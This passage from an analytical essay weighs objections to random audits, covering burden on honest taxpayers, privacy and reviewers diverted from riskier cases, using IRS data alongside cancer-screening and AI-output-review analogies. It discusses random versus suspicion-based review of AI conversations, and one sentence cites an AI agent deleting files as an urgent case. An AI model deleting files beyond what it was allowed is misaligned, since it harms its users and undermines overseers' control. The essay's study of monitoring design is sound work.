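A random audit can take days of an honest taxpayer's time and perhaps require paying an accountant. Henderson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that audits that find nothing can make people less compliant later. This objection stopped the American program in the 1990s.

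The evidence supports keeping the random sample but making it small and well designed. On the experiment's figures, about 2,120 of 4,000 random audits would end in no change, compared with 1,460 of 4,000 targeted ones. Choosing at random would burden about 660 more people a year with audits that end in no change, in an agency that closes nearly 500,000 audits. Adaptive Bin Sampling would add only about 40 to 70, although its estimates would be less steady than those from a fully random sample. A scoring formula that gets worse for lack of random data also burdens innocent people, because more targeted audits go to the wrong taxpayers.

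In other fields, the burden depends on what the check involves. Rereading a smear requires nothing more from the patient, just as reviewing a stored AI output requires nothing more from the user. A biopsy is painful and carries some risk, so the objection to performing one on someone with a negative test remains strong, and researchers may have to follow these patients over time instead.

### Privacy

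People who did nothing suspicious may reasonably expect that nobody will examine their affairs, and OpenAI makes a similar argument for showing reviewers only suspicious sessions. A small sample limits the intrusion. With 4,000 audits among about 160 million individual returns, the average taxpayer has about a one in 40,000 chance of being selected each year.

Researchers can also work on data with the identities removed, as Henderson and colleagues did. But an examiner auditing a return has to know whose it is and see the records behind it. The intrusion therefore affects few people, but it is severe for them.

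The objection partly stands, because none of this evidence shows that people would accept random review of their conversations with an AI system. Taxpayers have a legal duty to open their records, and patients provide a smear so that a laboratory will examine it. Someone who confides in an AI system may not have agreed to have the conversation reviewed. A company could sample only from customers who consent, but then the result would describe only those customers. It could also remove names before review, though the conversation itself may still identify the customer.

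### Reviewers taken from riskier cases

Random audits take time away from suspicious cases, and the IRS is short of staff. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It already leaves flagged cases unexamined. In 2023, it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets didn't add up. TIGTA reports that 163 never replied and that the IRS rejected the answers of another 182, but that it lacked the staff and time to audit any of them over the discrepancies.

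The loss from random audits looks small by comparison. In the experiment, a random audit found roughly $6,000 to $7,000 less than a targeted one. For 4,000 audits, that is less than $30 million a year, or about 0.1% of the $26.8 billion in extra tax that IRS examiners recommended in fiscal 2025. This is only a rough guide because the experiment used older returns. Line-by-line audits also take longer than most others, many of which the IRS conducts by post, so their share of examiners' time is larger than their 0.8% share of audits.

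The objection is strongest when a backlog contains urgent cases. If a bank sees a card being emptied, or a team sees an AI agent deleting files, they should deal with that first.

Elsewhere, automation could free up enough time for the checks. In the Swedish trial, dropping the second reading for low-risk images saved roughly 47,000 readings. Giving a random 5% of those images a second reading would add back about 2,500. These checks wouldn't reveal cancers that no radiologist can see on a mammogram, so the programme would still have to count interval cancers.
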